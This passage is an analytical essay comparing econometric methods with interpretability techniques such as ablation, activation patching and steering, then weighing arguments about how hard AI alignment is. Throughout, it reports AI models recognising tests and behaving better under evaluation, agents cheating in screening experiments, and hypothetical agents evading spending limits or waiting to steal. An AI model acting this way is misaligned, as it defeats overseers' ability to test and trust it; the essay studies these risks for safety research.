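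A designer needs to know less about an agent to restrict what it can do. If a payments agent cannot move more than $1,000 without a person's approval, the limit applies whatever the agent prefers. The agent could still split a large payment into small ones, so someone would have to watch for that and change the rule, as the FCC did with coded bids in its spectrum auctions.

The objection is much weaker for the companies that build networks, since they want revenue and want to avoid lawsuits. Designing audits of companies is also a familiar problem. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution, and those firms often reported readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran an experiment that randomly assigned some auditors to factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central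 fund and subjected them to spot checks. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Governments could pay for audits of AI companies in the same way. The auditors would still need tests that measure what a model does in ordinary use, and even an honest report can be misleading if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

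## Do cheap experiments make networks easier to study than economies?

In Gujarat, the researchers could assign auditors to factories at random. Economists can rarely run such experiments on the things they most want to explain, and until the 1980s they worked mostly with observational data. Anyone with a neural network's weights can experiment on it using only some computing time. Researchers who study networks therefore avoid the problem economists found hardest, but they still face some of the problems economists met after they began running experiments.

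### Thirteen murders per execution

Economists usually use regression in place of experiments. It estimates how an outcome changes with one factor while holding other recorded factors constant. Leamer (1983), in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, compared its users to a farmer who sees better crops under trees where birds roost and concludes that droppings help plants grow. Another farmer with the same data credits the shade. If droppings and shade always occur together, no calculation can separate their effects.

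Leamer's main example was the death penalty. A regression on murder rates in 44 American states in 1950 implied that each execution prevented 13 murders, with a standard error of 7. He then imagined five analysts who disagreed about which variables had to be in the regression. Each could drop the remaining variables or combine them in any proportions.

| Imaginary analyst | Variables always included | Most murders prevented per execution | Opposite extreme |
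|---|---|---|---|
| Right winger | Punishment | 22.6 | 0.9 prevented |
| Rational maximiser | Punishment, economic | 15.9 | 10.2 prevented |
| Eye for an eye | Chance of execution | 28.7 | 1.9 caused |
| Bleeding heart | Economic | 25.6 | 12.4 caused |
| Crime of passion | Economic, social | 17.3 | 4.1 caused |

Leamer concluded that the estimate was too fragile to believe. A later reply, *Sensitivity analyses of the deterrence hypothesis*, applied his method to well-known models of demand, production and education and concluded that the method was flawed. The criticism has merit, because the extreme estimates can come from mixtures of variables that no analyst would propose. But Leamer was right that economists often ran many regressions, perhaps thousands, and reported the ones they liked.

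More data would not have helped, because the main problem was structural uncertainty. Leamer compared collecting more of the same data to measuring a coin's thickness with more and more rulers when one needs a micrometer.

### Checking regressions against a lottery

In the mid-1970s an American programme called National Supported Work gave temporary jobs to people with poor prospects, including women on welfare and men who had left school early, been addicted to drugs or committed crimes. Administrators chose at random among qualified applicants, so the people who got places and those who didn't were alike at the start. In the year before the programme, the average earnings of the two groups of women differed by $2. Afterwards, the women who got places earned $851 a year more than those who didn't, and the men $886 more, in 1982 dollars.

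LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, set aside the rejected applicants and compared the trainees with people in national surveys, as an economist without a trial would have done. Comparing the men with male household heads in one survey suggested that training had lowered their earnings by about $15,600 a year. Comparing growth in earnings instead suggested a gain of $425 with that survey and $1,714 with another.

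A careful economist would have rejected the worst of these estimates, since those household heads had earned far more than the trainees before the programme began. LaLonde's more worrying comparison used surveyed women whose characteristics and earlier earnings closely matched the trainees'. It passed the same checks as the real trial but overestimated the effect by about $2,100. Imbens and Xu (2025) quote his warning that such evaluations may contain "large and unknown" biases.

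Economists responded by running more trials and, where they couldn't, looking for natural experiments, in which a rule or accident assigns people to groups for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke called this change the "credibility revolution" in a 2010 article. They credited better research designs more than the kind of sensitivity analysis Leamer had proposed.

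### The forty-first pupil

Schools with larger classes often serve richer towns, so a simple comparison can make large classes look good for children. Angrist and Lavy (1997), in *Using Maimonides' Rule to Estimate the Effect of Class Size*, got around this with a rule that Israeli schools take from the 12th-century scholar Maimonides. No class may have more than 40 pupils. If a year group has $e$ pupils, the rule predicts an average class size of

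$$\frac{e}{\lfloor (e-1)/40\rfloor + 1}$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. A year group of 40 makes one class of 40, and a year group of 41 makes two classes that average 20.5. The families on either side of the line should be much alike, because a birth or two decides which side a school is on. If scores jump at 41, smaller classes are the likely reason.

Suppose year groups just below the line have classes of 36 on average and score 70, and those just above have classes of 24 and score 73. (These figures are invented, and the classes differ from the formula because schools don't follow it exactly.) Each extra pupil then costs

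$$\frac{73-70}{36-24} = 0.25 \text{ points}$$

The calculation assumes that crossing the enrolment threshold affects scores only through class size. AcaWiki's *Using Maimonides' rule to estimate the effect of class size* adds the assumption that parents do not exploit the rule selectively, for example by choosing a school because its year group is about to split into smaller classes.

In data from the early 1990s, smaller classes substantially raised fifth-graders' scores in mathematics and reading and moderately raised fourth-graders' reading scores. Third-graders showed no clear effect, and Angrist and Lavy thought problems with that year's tests might be the reason. Disadvantaged pupils seemed to gain most.

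Angrist, Lavy and colleagues repeated the study in *Maimonides' Rule Redux* (2019), with the same country and rule, two of the same researchers, and larger samples from 2002 to 2011. The rule still changed class sizes strongly, but smaller classes no longer raised scores. They also found too many schools with just enough pupils for an extra class, so somebody was probably adjusting the numbers. When they instead estimated enrolment from pupils' birthdays, which a head teacher can't change, they still got a precise estimate of zero effect. The study's design can't show why the effect disappeared.

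### What a clean estimate leaves out

Angus Deaton raised this difficulty in 2010. A trial measures the average effect on its participants under the conditions at the time, and an economist who does not know why a treatment worked has little basis for saying where else it will. James Heckman objected that a natural experiment covers only the people whose situation was changed by the rule behind it. The Israeli study covers year groups near 41 or 81 pupils, so a minister who wants to cut classes from 25 to 20 learns little from it.

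A policy's effect can also change with scale. In 1996, California began paying schools to cut class sizes in the early grades from about 30 pupils to 20, partly because a trial in Tennessee had gone well. The schools had to hire many inexperienced teachers at once, a problem that a trial in a few dozen schools could not have revealed. Christopher Jepsen and Steven Rivkin found that the teachers' inexperience offset part of the gain from smaller classes.

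Guido Imbens's *Better LATE Than Nothing* replies to Deaton and Heckman. LATE stands for local average treatment effect, the average effect on the people whose treatment a natural experiment changed. Imbens argues that a credible answer about some people is worth having. That is a good defence of the estimate, but Deaton objects to using it elsewhere.

### Three ways to intervene on a network

Network researchers can run better-controlled experiments than any of these economists, and they use three main kinds.

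Ablation switches off a part of the network, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs. Steering adds a chosen pattern to the internal numbers while the network runs, as Abdelnabi and Salem did with the signal for being tested. Researchers often find such a pattern by subtracting the average internal numbers over one set of texts, such as rude ones, from the average over a contrasting set, such as polite ones. Activation patching replaces a part's internal numbers with those it had on another input.

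Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary". If the second "John" is changed to "Mary", the answer should be "John". Kevin Wang and co-authors used this kind of sentence in 2022 to study GPT-2. A researcher can look for the part of the network that carries the difference between the two prompts in three steps, shown here with invented scores.

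1. She runs the clean prompt, records every internal number, and finds that "Mary" scores 4 points more than "John".
2. She runs the altered prompt. The margin for "Mary" is now −1, so the network prefers "John".
3. She runs the altered prompt again, but overwrites one part's numbers with those from step 1 and lets the rest of the computation continue. The margin rises to 3.

The patch has restored

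$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{altered}}}{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{altered}}} = \frac{3-(-1)}{4-(-1)} = 80\%$$

of the difference. By repeating step 3 for every part, she gets a map of where information about the names passes through the network.

The 80% depends on how she measures the answer. If only the two names are possible, margins of 4, −1 and 3 give "Mary" a probability of 98%, 27% and 95%. Measured by probability, the same patch restores 96% of the difference. Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda found in 2023 that changing the measure, or how the input is altered, can change which parts look important. Leamer's complaint about analysts' choices therefore applies to network experiments too, though a researcher can run every version and report them all.

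### What exact copies buy

National Supported Work cost about $9,100 for each woman on welfare and $6,800 for each of the other trainees, net of the value of what they produced. LaLonde reports that 72% of the trainees and 68% of the rejected applicants took part in the interview scheduled 27 months after the start, so even this trial had missing data. Patching one part of a network for one prompt costs almost nothing, every copy of the network can be measured, and nobody has to go without a job to provide a comparison.

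A network researcher sees the outcome for every prompt both with and without the patch. The two runs are identical up to the patch, so only the patch can explain the difference between them. Economists never see the same woman both with and without the programme, so they have to compare group averages.

So the researcher can be sure that overwriting those numbers raised the margin by 4 points, but several kinds of evidence show that they may be able to conclude little else from this.

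### Parts that stand in for one another

A network can compensate for damage. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes cases where researchers switched off one part and others took over its job, and cases where many separate groups of components did exactly the same thing. Wang and co-authors had earlier disabled the components in GPT-2 that usually supplied the name, and backup components began supplying it instead. In 2023 Tom McGrath and co-authors found such compensation even in a model trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts during training and so would teach a network to cope with losing some.

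Ablation understates what a part does when other parts compensate for its loss. If a part supplies 3 of the 4 points of margin, switching it off should leave 1. If a backup then adds 2, the margin is 3, and the part appears to be worth only 1 point.

Ablation and patching can even give opposite answers. Suppose two parts handle a piece of information that the altered prompt lacks.

| How the parts work | Switch one off, clean prompt | Patch one, altered prompt |
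|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | Answer unchanged | Answer fully restored |
| Both are needed | Answer lost | Nothing restored |

If either of two parts of a network is enough to produce a behavior, patching either one alone restores the full behavior, and ablating either one alone has no effect. Researchers need both experiments, and preferably also one on the two parts together.

Economists have a version of this problem. Heckman and co-authors showed that many people who are randomly denied a place in a job-training trial find training elsewhere, so the trial compares the programme with the next-best option rather than with no training. Unlike the economists, a network researcher can prevent compensation by holding the later parts at their original values. She should do this to find out what a part normally does. But if she wants to remove an ability by deleting the part, she should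 let the later parts compensate, because they will also do so in the finished network.

### States that no input produces

Patching gives one part of a network the activations from one sentence while the rest processes another, a combination that no real sentence may produce. Setting an activation to zero when it normally stays near 50, or steering very hard, may also put the network in a state that no real sentence would.

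Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed in 2023 how this can mislead. In a simplified version of their example, a part holds two numbers, which are (1, 0) on the clean prompt and (−1, 0) on the altered one. Nothing later in the network uses the first number. The second is 0 on every natural input, but later parts would react strongly if it were not.

Now a researcher patches along the diagonal, raising both numbers in the altered state equally until their sum matches the clean state's. This gives (0, 1), and the answer changes because the later parts of the network react to the second number. She would conclude that the diagonal direction carries the information, though the network ignores the first number and never varies the second on its own. The intervention changed the answer by a route the network does not normally use.

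A researcher who patches a network's activations can check whether the patched states fall within the range that real inputs produce. Economists would like to do the same for an untried policy, but they can't generate the missing cases.

### A fact located in one place and edited in another

Kevin Meng and co-authors (2022) used a form of patching to find where a language model stores facts. They scrambled the internal numbers for a name such as "Space Needle", so that the model no longer answered "Seattle", and then restored the original numbers one place at a time. Restoring them in certain middle layers brought the answer back. When the researchers changed the weights there, the model began to give a different city.

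Peter Hase and co-authors found in 2023 that the places identified in this way gave almost no guidance about which layer would be best to edit, even though the method seems to show where the fact was. Quanta Magazine quotes one of the team, Asma Ghandeharioun of Google DeepMind, as saying that many things in this field seem certain until someone looks closely.

The result is less strange given that information about the Space Needle passes through many layers before it reaches the answer. A change at any of these layers may alter the answer, and the layer where restoring the numbers helps most need not be the easiest to rewrite. Patching shows where information passes, but not necessarily where an engineer should intervene.

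### Other prompts

Researchers have also found, according to Quanta Magazine, that a model may use different procedures for variations of the same task, for no apparent reason. The 80% figure for Mary and John may therefore not hold when the sentence starts with John or is about a hospital.

Steering has a similar problem. Joschka Braun and co-authors (2025) tried steering patterns built from seven types of prompt. All seven moved the model's behaviour in the intended direction on average, but the effect varied widely and often went the wrong way on individual inputs. For example, if steering adds 3 points on 70 prompts and subtracts 2 on the other 30, the average gain is 1.5 points, even though steering has the opposite of the intended effect on 30% of prompts. If a job-training programme helped most people and harmed some, a trial would also show only the average effect, but a network researcher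 can find out which 30 prompts went the wrong way.

### Benchmarks with known answers

Researchers have recently begun testing these methods on tasks where they can check the result. AxBench, which Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and co-authors published in 2025, compared ways of making two small Google models write about a given concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any of the steering methods. The difference between two averages was best at detecting whether a text involved a concept. Sparse autoencoders, the programs that search a network for rarely active directions, were not competitive at either task.

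The *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (2025), by Aaron Mueller and co-authors, tested how well methods could find where a network holds a particular variable, such as the carried digit in an addition. Methods that learned from examples labelled with that variable did best. The directions that sparse autoencoders found were no better than single neurons. The interpretability pilot on Gemma had similar results.

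Maxime Méloux and co-authors (2025) studied networks small enough that they could examine every candidate explanation. The networks computed simple logical functions, and many different circuits inside each one reproduced its behaviour. A single circuit could also have several interpretations that fitted equally well. As with the farmers under the trees, the evidence fitted rival explanations, even though these experiments were perfect.

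To test whether a network follows some algorithm, researchers match the algorithm's variables to patterns in the network's internal numbers, swap the patterns between inputs, and check that the output changes as the algorithm implies. Denis Sutter and co-authors (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the matching rule can be complicated enough. With such a rule, even untrained language models passed the test perfectly on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Researchers can avoid this by allowing only simple rules, such as straight-line directions, but then the conclusion depends on networks storing the variables that way.

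### Choosing what to change

Economists usually know what their variables are before they begin. One example is class size, which a minister can change. In a neural network, the neurons are easy to pick out, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) explains that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, as do attention heads, the components that move information between words. Researchers therefore have to decide what the network's parts are, and they do not yet agree on what a feature is.

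*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues, much as Hendry does for molecules, that a network has no single correct division into parts and that the best division depends on the question. It also points out that researchers use "feature" both for a pattern inside the network and for the thing in the world that the pattern stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A patch changes only the pattern, so the claim that the pattern stands for the bridge needs separate evidence.

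Even a perfect experiment gives ambiguous results if the variable it changes combines things with different effects. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines gave a medical example in 2004. Total cholesterol is the sum of two main types, and doctors then thought that one was harmful and the other protective. Two treatments that raise the total by the same amount can therefore have opposite effects on the heart, so "the effect of total cholesterol" has no definite value. A direction in a network that mixes "Texas" with "oil" would have the same problem. Steering along it might change the answer about a state capital in one prompt and about an industry in another.

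The right variable may also be one that nobody would guess. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that learned to add numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock. A person would add 9 and 7 to get 16, then subtract 12. The network in effect turned 9 into 270° and 7 into 210° and combined the angles to get 480°, which is the same as 120°, or four o'clock. A researcher looking for the subtraction could have patched for months without finding it.

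The choice of variable also determines how widely a result generalises. Some image classifiers have recognised fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Suppose someone ablates each part of such a network in turn, tests the network on anglers' photographs, and finds the part that matters most for the answer "fish". Her experiment is sound and would replicate on more photographs of the same kind. But if the part detects fingers and she labels it "fish", she will wrongly expect it to work on a fish in the sea. Labelling it "fingers" would let her predict that failure without running the test.

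Deaton likewise asked economists to learn why an effect occurs before expecting it to hold elsewhere. Network researchers can look for the reason much faster. Angrist and Lavy needed another decade of school records to learn that their result had faded, while anyone with a network's weights can try a thousand new prompts in a few hours. But researchers can only try prompts they have thought of, and a model that can detect a test may behave differently in use.

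Results also need to hold for the next release, where part 212 may do something different. Rerunning the experiments is easy, but it measures the new model instead of predicting its behavior. To predict that behavior, a researcher has to describe her finding in terms that apply to both versions. Economists can do that with class size, but the Israeli result still didn't last.

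## What do these comparisons imply about how hard alignment is?

People who worry about AI risk often draw on other sciences to estimate how hard alignment will be. Some compare neural networks to the weather or to ecosystems, and some call today's methods alchemy. These comparisons are usually partly right, but none implies anything about alignment without a further premise, and most of the disagreement is about those premises.

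### Meteorologists and molecules

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue that researchers should not expect to understand AI models from their smallest parts, just as meteorologists do not track every molecule of air. A model is a complex system with countless parts that influence one another weakly, and scientists usually study such systems through their large-scale properties.

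They also argue that an advanced model is too large for a short explanation to capture fully. Its weights take up terabytes, while a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte. An explanation that short would be a billion times smaller than the model. If it captured everything the model does, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that worked as well. A short explanation must therefore leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

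Past results have also been disappointing. Saliency maps are meant to show which parts of an image a network relied on, but researchers found in 2020 that the maps barely changed when they replaced the weights in some of the network's layers with random numbers. In 2023 a Google DeepMind team spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, used for a single task. When the team changed the format of the task slightly, those components explained less of the model's behavior.

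The comparison with meteorology is the weakest of these arguments. Meteorologists can ignore individual molecules because physicists have worked out why this is safe. The average over $N$ independent molecules fluctuates by about one part in $\sqrt{N}$, so the pressure of a cubic millimetre of air, which contains about $2.5\times10^{16}$ molecules, fluctuates by less than one part in a hundred million. Physicists can also derive forecasters' equations for pressure and wind from the motion of the molecules. Nobody has derived similar large-scale equations for what a trained network does. Air molecules are also nearly interchangeable, whereas training gives each weight its own value, so an average over weights may lose important information.

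The argument from size is better, but it also counts against representation engineering, the alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer. In that approach, researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or suppress them. The argument applies here because a description at that level also leaves out unusual cases.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts of Stanford replies to sceptics that networks should be easier to understand than organisms, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. He adds that biologists are not discouraged by the harder task. His argument is only half right, because engineers build the training process, which then produces the mechanism. Potts also concedes that interpretability has had no clear safety success. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025,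 people noticed from its answers, and as far as is publicly known, fixing it did not require looking inside the model.

*The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more hopeful. Amodei argues that testers cannot rely on outward behaviour to detect deception, just as asking people whether they are terrorists would not reveal the terrorists. He wants something like an MRI scan for models, and would bet strongly on having one within five to ten years. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, perhaps 3% of the total, since he thinks even a small model may have a billion.

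Hendrycks and Hiscott answer that a real MRI scan shows which areas of the brain are active but cannot trace a thought neuron by neuron. That is fair, but it suggests why their argument from size proves less than they think. A doctor can find a tumour without explaining the brain, and a researcher who only wants to know whether a model is treating a prompt as a test likewise needs much less than a complete explanation of the model.

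### Is there a quicker way than running the agent?

*Computational irreducibility* means that nobody can find out what a system will do faster than by working through every step. The one-weight network from the first section does not have this property. Its weight after $t$ training steps is

$$w_t = 3 - 2\,(0.2)^t$$

so anyone can calculate the fiftieth step without the first 49. Stephen Wolfram, who introduced the idea in the 1980s, gives a contrasting example called Rule 30. It is a row of black and white cells, and each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Nobody knows a general shortcut for finding the colour of the middle cell after a million steps.

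*The limited upside of interpretability* (2022) compares advanced AI agents to ecosystems, which ecologists have argued are often irreducible because species interact in complicated ways and create new conditions for one another. Advanced AI agents will plausibly do the same in their surroundings. If so, the most efficient way to predict an agent's behavior is to run it in the exact environment where it will work, rather than to study its internals. The essay cites the Human Brain Project as a warning, since it spent years and $1.6 billion trying to simulate a brain from its neurons up, with little success.

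Scientists can still make rough predictions about irreducible systems. An ecologist may not know which tree will fill a gap in a forest, but can estimate the mix of species across the whole forest. Biologists can also explain why most sexually reproducing species have about as many sons as daughters. Such predictions are robust but narrow, so the essay recommends simple safety plans that rely on them, such as limiting what an agent can do.

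A commenter objected that rough predictions may be enough to answer the important questions about AI. Nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, without running it, but anyone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will beat a human. Similarly, researchers might find that a model checks whether it is being tested and changes its behavior accordingly, without being able to predict anything else about it.

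Weather forecasting supports the commenter. No computer could follow the atmosphere molecule by molecule, yet forecasters calculate next week's weather within hours because they leave out most of the detail. Irreducibility rules out a perfect shortcut and says little about useful ones. (Nor has anyone proved that AI agents are irreducible.)

Running the agent is also a much better option for AI developers than for ecologists, who cannot copy a forest, because developers can run thousands of copies of a model in simulated offices and banks. But the argument requires running the agent in its exact environment, and developers cannot copy the real world with real power at stake.

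### Alchemy and the first real attempt

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says that AI used to be a science because researchers were trying to understand thinking, even though they failed. He says most now build enormous networks without trying to understand thinking. He also sees three obstacles to alignment.

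1. Research that shows how to aim a model also shows how to make it more capable, and the gains in capability will probably come first.
2. Without a mature science, regulators cannot tell real solutions from false ones. One company will say that its model rarely uses bad words, and another that its model has failed a test of deception, and officials will have no accepted theory for judging either claim.
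3. Some part of the theory has to work the first time it matters, in conditions that no laboratory can reproduce.

To explain the third, Soares imagines making a man called Bob the pretend dictator of a town to see whether he can be trusted with a country. Bob knows that the townspeople can still overpower him, so his good behaviour shows little about what he would do with an army.

Soares also points out that a theory can pass every available test and still fail outside the range those tests cover. Newton's formula for momentum is wrong by about one part in three billion for a satellite in low orbit. At 90% of the speed of light, the true momentum is 2.3 times what the formula gives. Astronomers had only small hints of the problem, such as a slight anomaly in Mercury's orbit.

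Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky expanded the case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose eleventh chapter is titled "An Alchemy, Not a Science". Steven Adler's review summarises the book's contrast between AI and space flight. Rocket engineers can navigate precisely to places nobody has visited, while AI companies cannot reliably give their systems particular goals. If a spacecraft crashes, its owners can pay for another attempt, but Yudkowsky and Soares believe that losing control of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone.

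Yudkowsky and Soares do not find good behaviour in training very reassuring. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that a system that predicts birds does not become a bird, and that whatever makes a model seem friendly will probably not make it deeply friendly. They also reject plans to have AI systems do the alignment research. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* puts their objection as the question of who would align the aligner. The automated screening experiments of 2026 only partly answer this, since the agents reduced failures that people had already learned to measure.

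Critics say the book offers too little evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that it relies on vague theory, parables and analogies. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, finds many of its examples confusing and says its premises are not fully explained.

People largely agree that the field resembles alchemy. Even Simon and colleagues, who are optimistic, write that training large models "remains more alchemy than science". Rahimi, who made the same charge in 2017, wanted better experiments, whereas Soares thinks researchers may run out of experiments. But people have often succeeded without a theory, as BASF's chemists did with ammonia. Working this way leads to disaster only if the third obstacle is real, so that builders get no chance to correct a mistake.

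A commenter on Soares's essay used the Wright brothers to argue the opposite. The brothers found that much of the published data on wings was wrong, so they collected their own. They solved the problem of steering once their gliders flew well enough for them to practise. On this view, nobody can work out control in advance, and control improves alongside capability. The example is good, but the brothers could learn this way only because they survived their crashes.

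### Waiting for a theory

Simon and colleagues give safety as one of their three reasons for wanting learning mechanics. Governments will probably have to regulate AI, and it is hard to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly. They argue that even if AI explains itself before people can explain it, the people overseeing AI will need a theory they can read, unless they trust AI systems to police themselves.

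They note that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop, but hope to solve their list of open problems within one. Amodei thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If he is even roughly right, the theory will come too late to help with the first such systems.

The critic in *Quick Paper Review* doubts that such a theory would help much anyway, since it would not show what a particular model has learned. The critic also reports that engineers who train large language models say they have not found the academic theory useful. A commenter replied that this failure is informative because it suggests the complexity lies in the training data. The critic was unconvinced, and pointed to a much simpler toy model of how networks store more concepts than they have neurons. At least one leading AI company uses techniques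 based on that model.

Jesse Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, also thinks the data matter most, and compares the goal to materials science. Engineers improved steam engines by trial and error, scientists found laws for gases and heat, and later physicists explained those laws by the motion of particles. Physicists can now sometimes work out a recipe for a material with the properties they want. Hoogland hopes developers will one day choose training data the same way, to produce a model with specified values.

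Hoogland relies on singular learning theory, a framework due to Sumio Watanabe, which describes a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. For $n$ training examples, it gives each possible solution a score, called its free energy:

$$F = nL + \lambda \ln n$$

Learning favours the solution with the lowest $F = nL + \lambda \log n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, $L$ is the solution's loss and $\lambda$ measures its complexity. As an invented example, suppose a model can learn either to agree with the user, with a loss of 0.02 and a complexity of 5, or to give the correct answer, with a loss of 0.01 and a complexity of 10. The two scores are equal at about 4,200 examples, so the model learns to agree if it has fewer than that and to be correct if it has more. Developers would want to know this number before training, but nobody knows the complexity of honesty.

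Hoogland acknowledges that the formula applies to an idealised learner and not to gradient descent, and he relies on experiments to show how well it carries over. His method for predicting behaviour on new data also works best when the new data differ only slightly from the old. He does not discuss an advantage of materials science, which is that a steel beam cannot recognise that it is being tested, as a neural network might.

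### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much understanding they need. The ambitious camp wants to understand networks completely, while the pragmatic camp wants to solve particular safety problems with whatever methods work.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed its approach. Attempts to explain networks completely had disappointed the team, partly because networks compensate when researchers disable a component. The team now chooses a long-term goal, finds a task on today's models that measures progress towards it, and tries the simplest method first.

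The main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the model's rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a pattern associated with this recognition from the model's internal activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and it worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years working on. The correction was only partial, so the true rate may have been higher.

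*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an OpenAI researcher's personal opinion, argues that the pragmatic approach is like fixing broken software by changing settings until it works. Someone who does not know why a fix works cannot know when it will stop working, and future AI will probably differ a great deal from today's models. As evidence of progress, the essay reports that in 2022 researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, with 64 channels each, to explain how GPT-2 completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. OpenAI's researchers can now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but only in small models that they trained to be easy to interpret. Every existing method still scores zero on the strictest measures of explanation.

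A critic replied that AI models absorb much of the world's detail, and that no person could hold all of it. The critic sees little difference between the camps if the ambitious one settles for answers that are merely more reliable.

The pragmatic camp is like Mittasch's team at BASF, which needed a catalyst that worked, and its insistence on measurable tasks resembles forecast verification. The ambitious camp wants the kind of explanation Gerhard Ertl gave of how the catalyst works, more than sixty years after the team found it. Like Lucas, it also wants to find something that stays the same when conditions change.

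Each camp has the weakness of the science it takes as a model. The ambitious camp's work may take sixty years. The pragmatic camp can optimise for the wrong measurement. Google DeepMind's example is a lie detector that catches only models that openly write down their plan to lie. A commenter on its post added that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for.

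Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, thinks partial understanding of a model could be enough if researchers combine it with other methods. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of a 2025 interview with him, detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people "muddle through". At those rates, the tools have an 81% chance of detecting any given concept. If a harmful plan involves ten concepts and the misses are independent, the tools will miss all ten about once in 16 million times. But if the tools always miss the same tenth of concepts, a plan that uses only those will escape every time. The independence of errors matters a great deal here, as it does with related climate models.

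### Learning from failure

How hard alignment is depends above all on whether developers can learn from their failures. Weather forecasters and catalyst chemists failed often, but they could tell when they had failed, and they could recover and try again.

Hoogland describes a steamboat boiler explosion that killed ten people at Norwich in 1817. Afterward, a committee of the British Parliament recommended safety valves, pressure tests, and wrought iron instead of cast iron, although nobody yet had a good theory of heat. Hoogland compares these measures to the guardrails and capability tests that AI developers use now. The boiler makers, however, learned from a disaster that was obvious and limited to one place.

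Recent events support both an optimistic and a pessimistic reading. In the screening experiments of 2026, the researchers caught some of the agents cheating and published the count. Fields learn from failures reported in this way, and these failures did almost no harm.

A pessimist would answer that the count includes only the cheating researchers noticed. Apollo Research also expected to learn little from its tests of Claude Opus 4.6 because of the model's evaluation awareness, and Claude Mythos mostly did not reveal its evaluation awareness in its written reasoning. A falling number of recorded failures can therefore mean that models are behaving better or that testers are seeing less, as they were when Sonnet 4.5 had a recorded rate of 0% in 2025.

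The two readings concern different kinds of failure. Sycophancy and clumsy cheating show up in ordinary use, so developers can work on them by trial and error, as chemists do with a bad catalyst. Deception by a model that recognises tests is harder to detect. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* compares people judging very capable AI to an eight-year-old choosing between adult job applicants, some of whom are manipulative. Even after hiring many people, she would learn little if she never found out which of them had cheated her.

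Whether people can recover from a failure matters as much as how visible it is. Suppose each new generation of models has a 10% chance of a serious alignment failure. Over ten generations, the chance of at least one is $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. If people can recover from such failures, developers will probably learn from one or two of them and improve. If the first failure is final, there is only about a 35% chance of getting through all ten generations. Yudkowsky and Soares could therefore agree with an optimist about how often alignment methods fail and still disagree strongly about the danger.

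Developers have some control over how much damage a failure does. They can give a payments agent a limit of $1,000 and raise it to $10,000 only after a year without problems. If the agent makes honest mistakes, developers will probably discover them while the sums are small. Raising limits gradually is the strongest reply to Soares, because it replaces one critical attempt with many smaller ones.

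Gradually trusting an agent with more money fails if the agent would steal only when the limit reached a million dollars, since it would pass every earlier stage. No one has shown that today's models plan that far ahead, but the experiments described here do not rule out that later models will. Gradual trust therefore works if the faults that matter appear early, and developers cannot establish this from the agent's good record alone. They would need evidence from inside the model, or from tests that the model cannot distinguish from real work.

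Potts would divide the effort similarly. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely for now on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest seriously in interpretability, because he expects those tests to stop working as the stakes rise.
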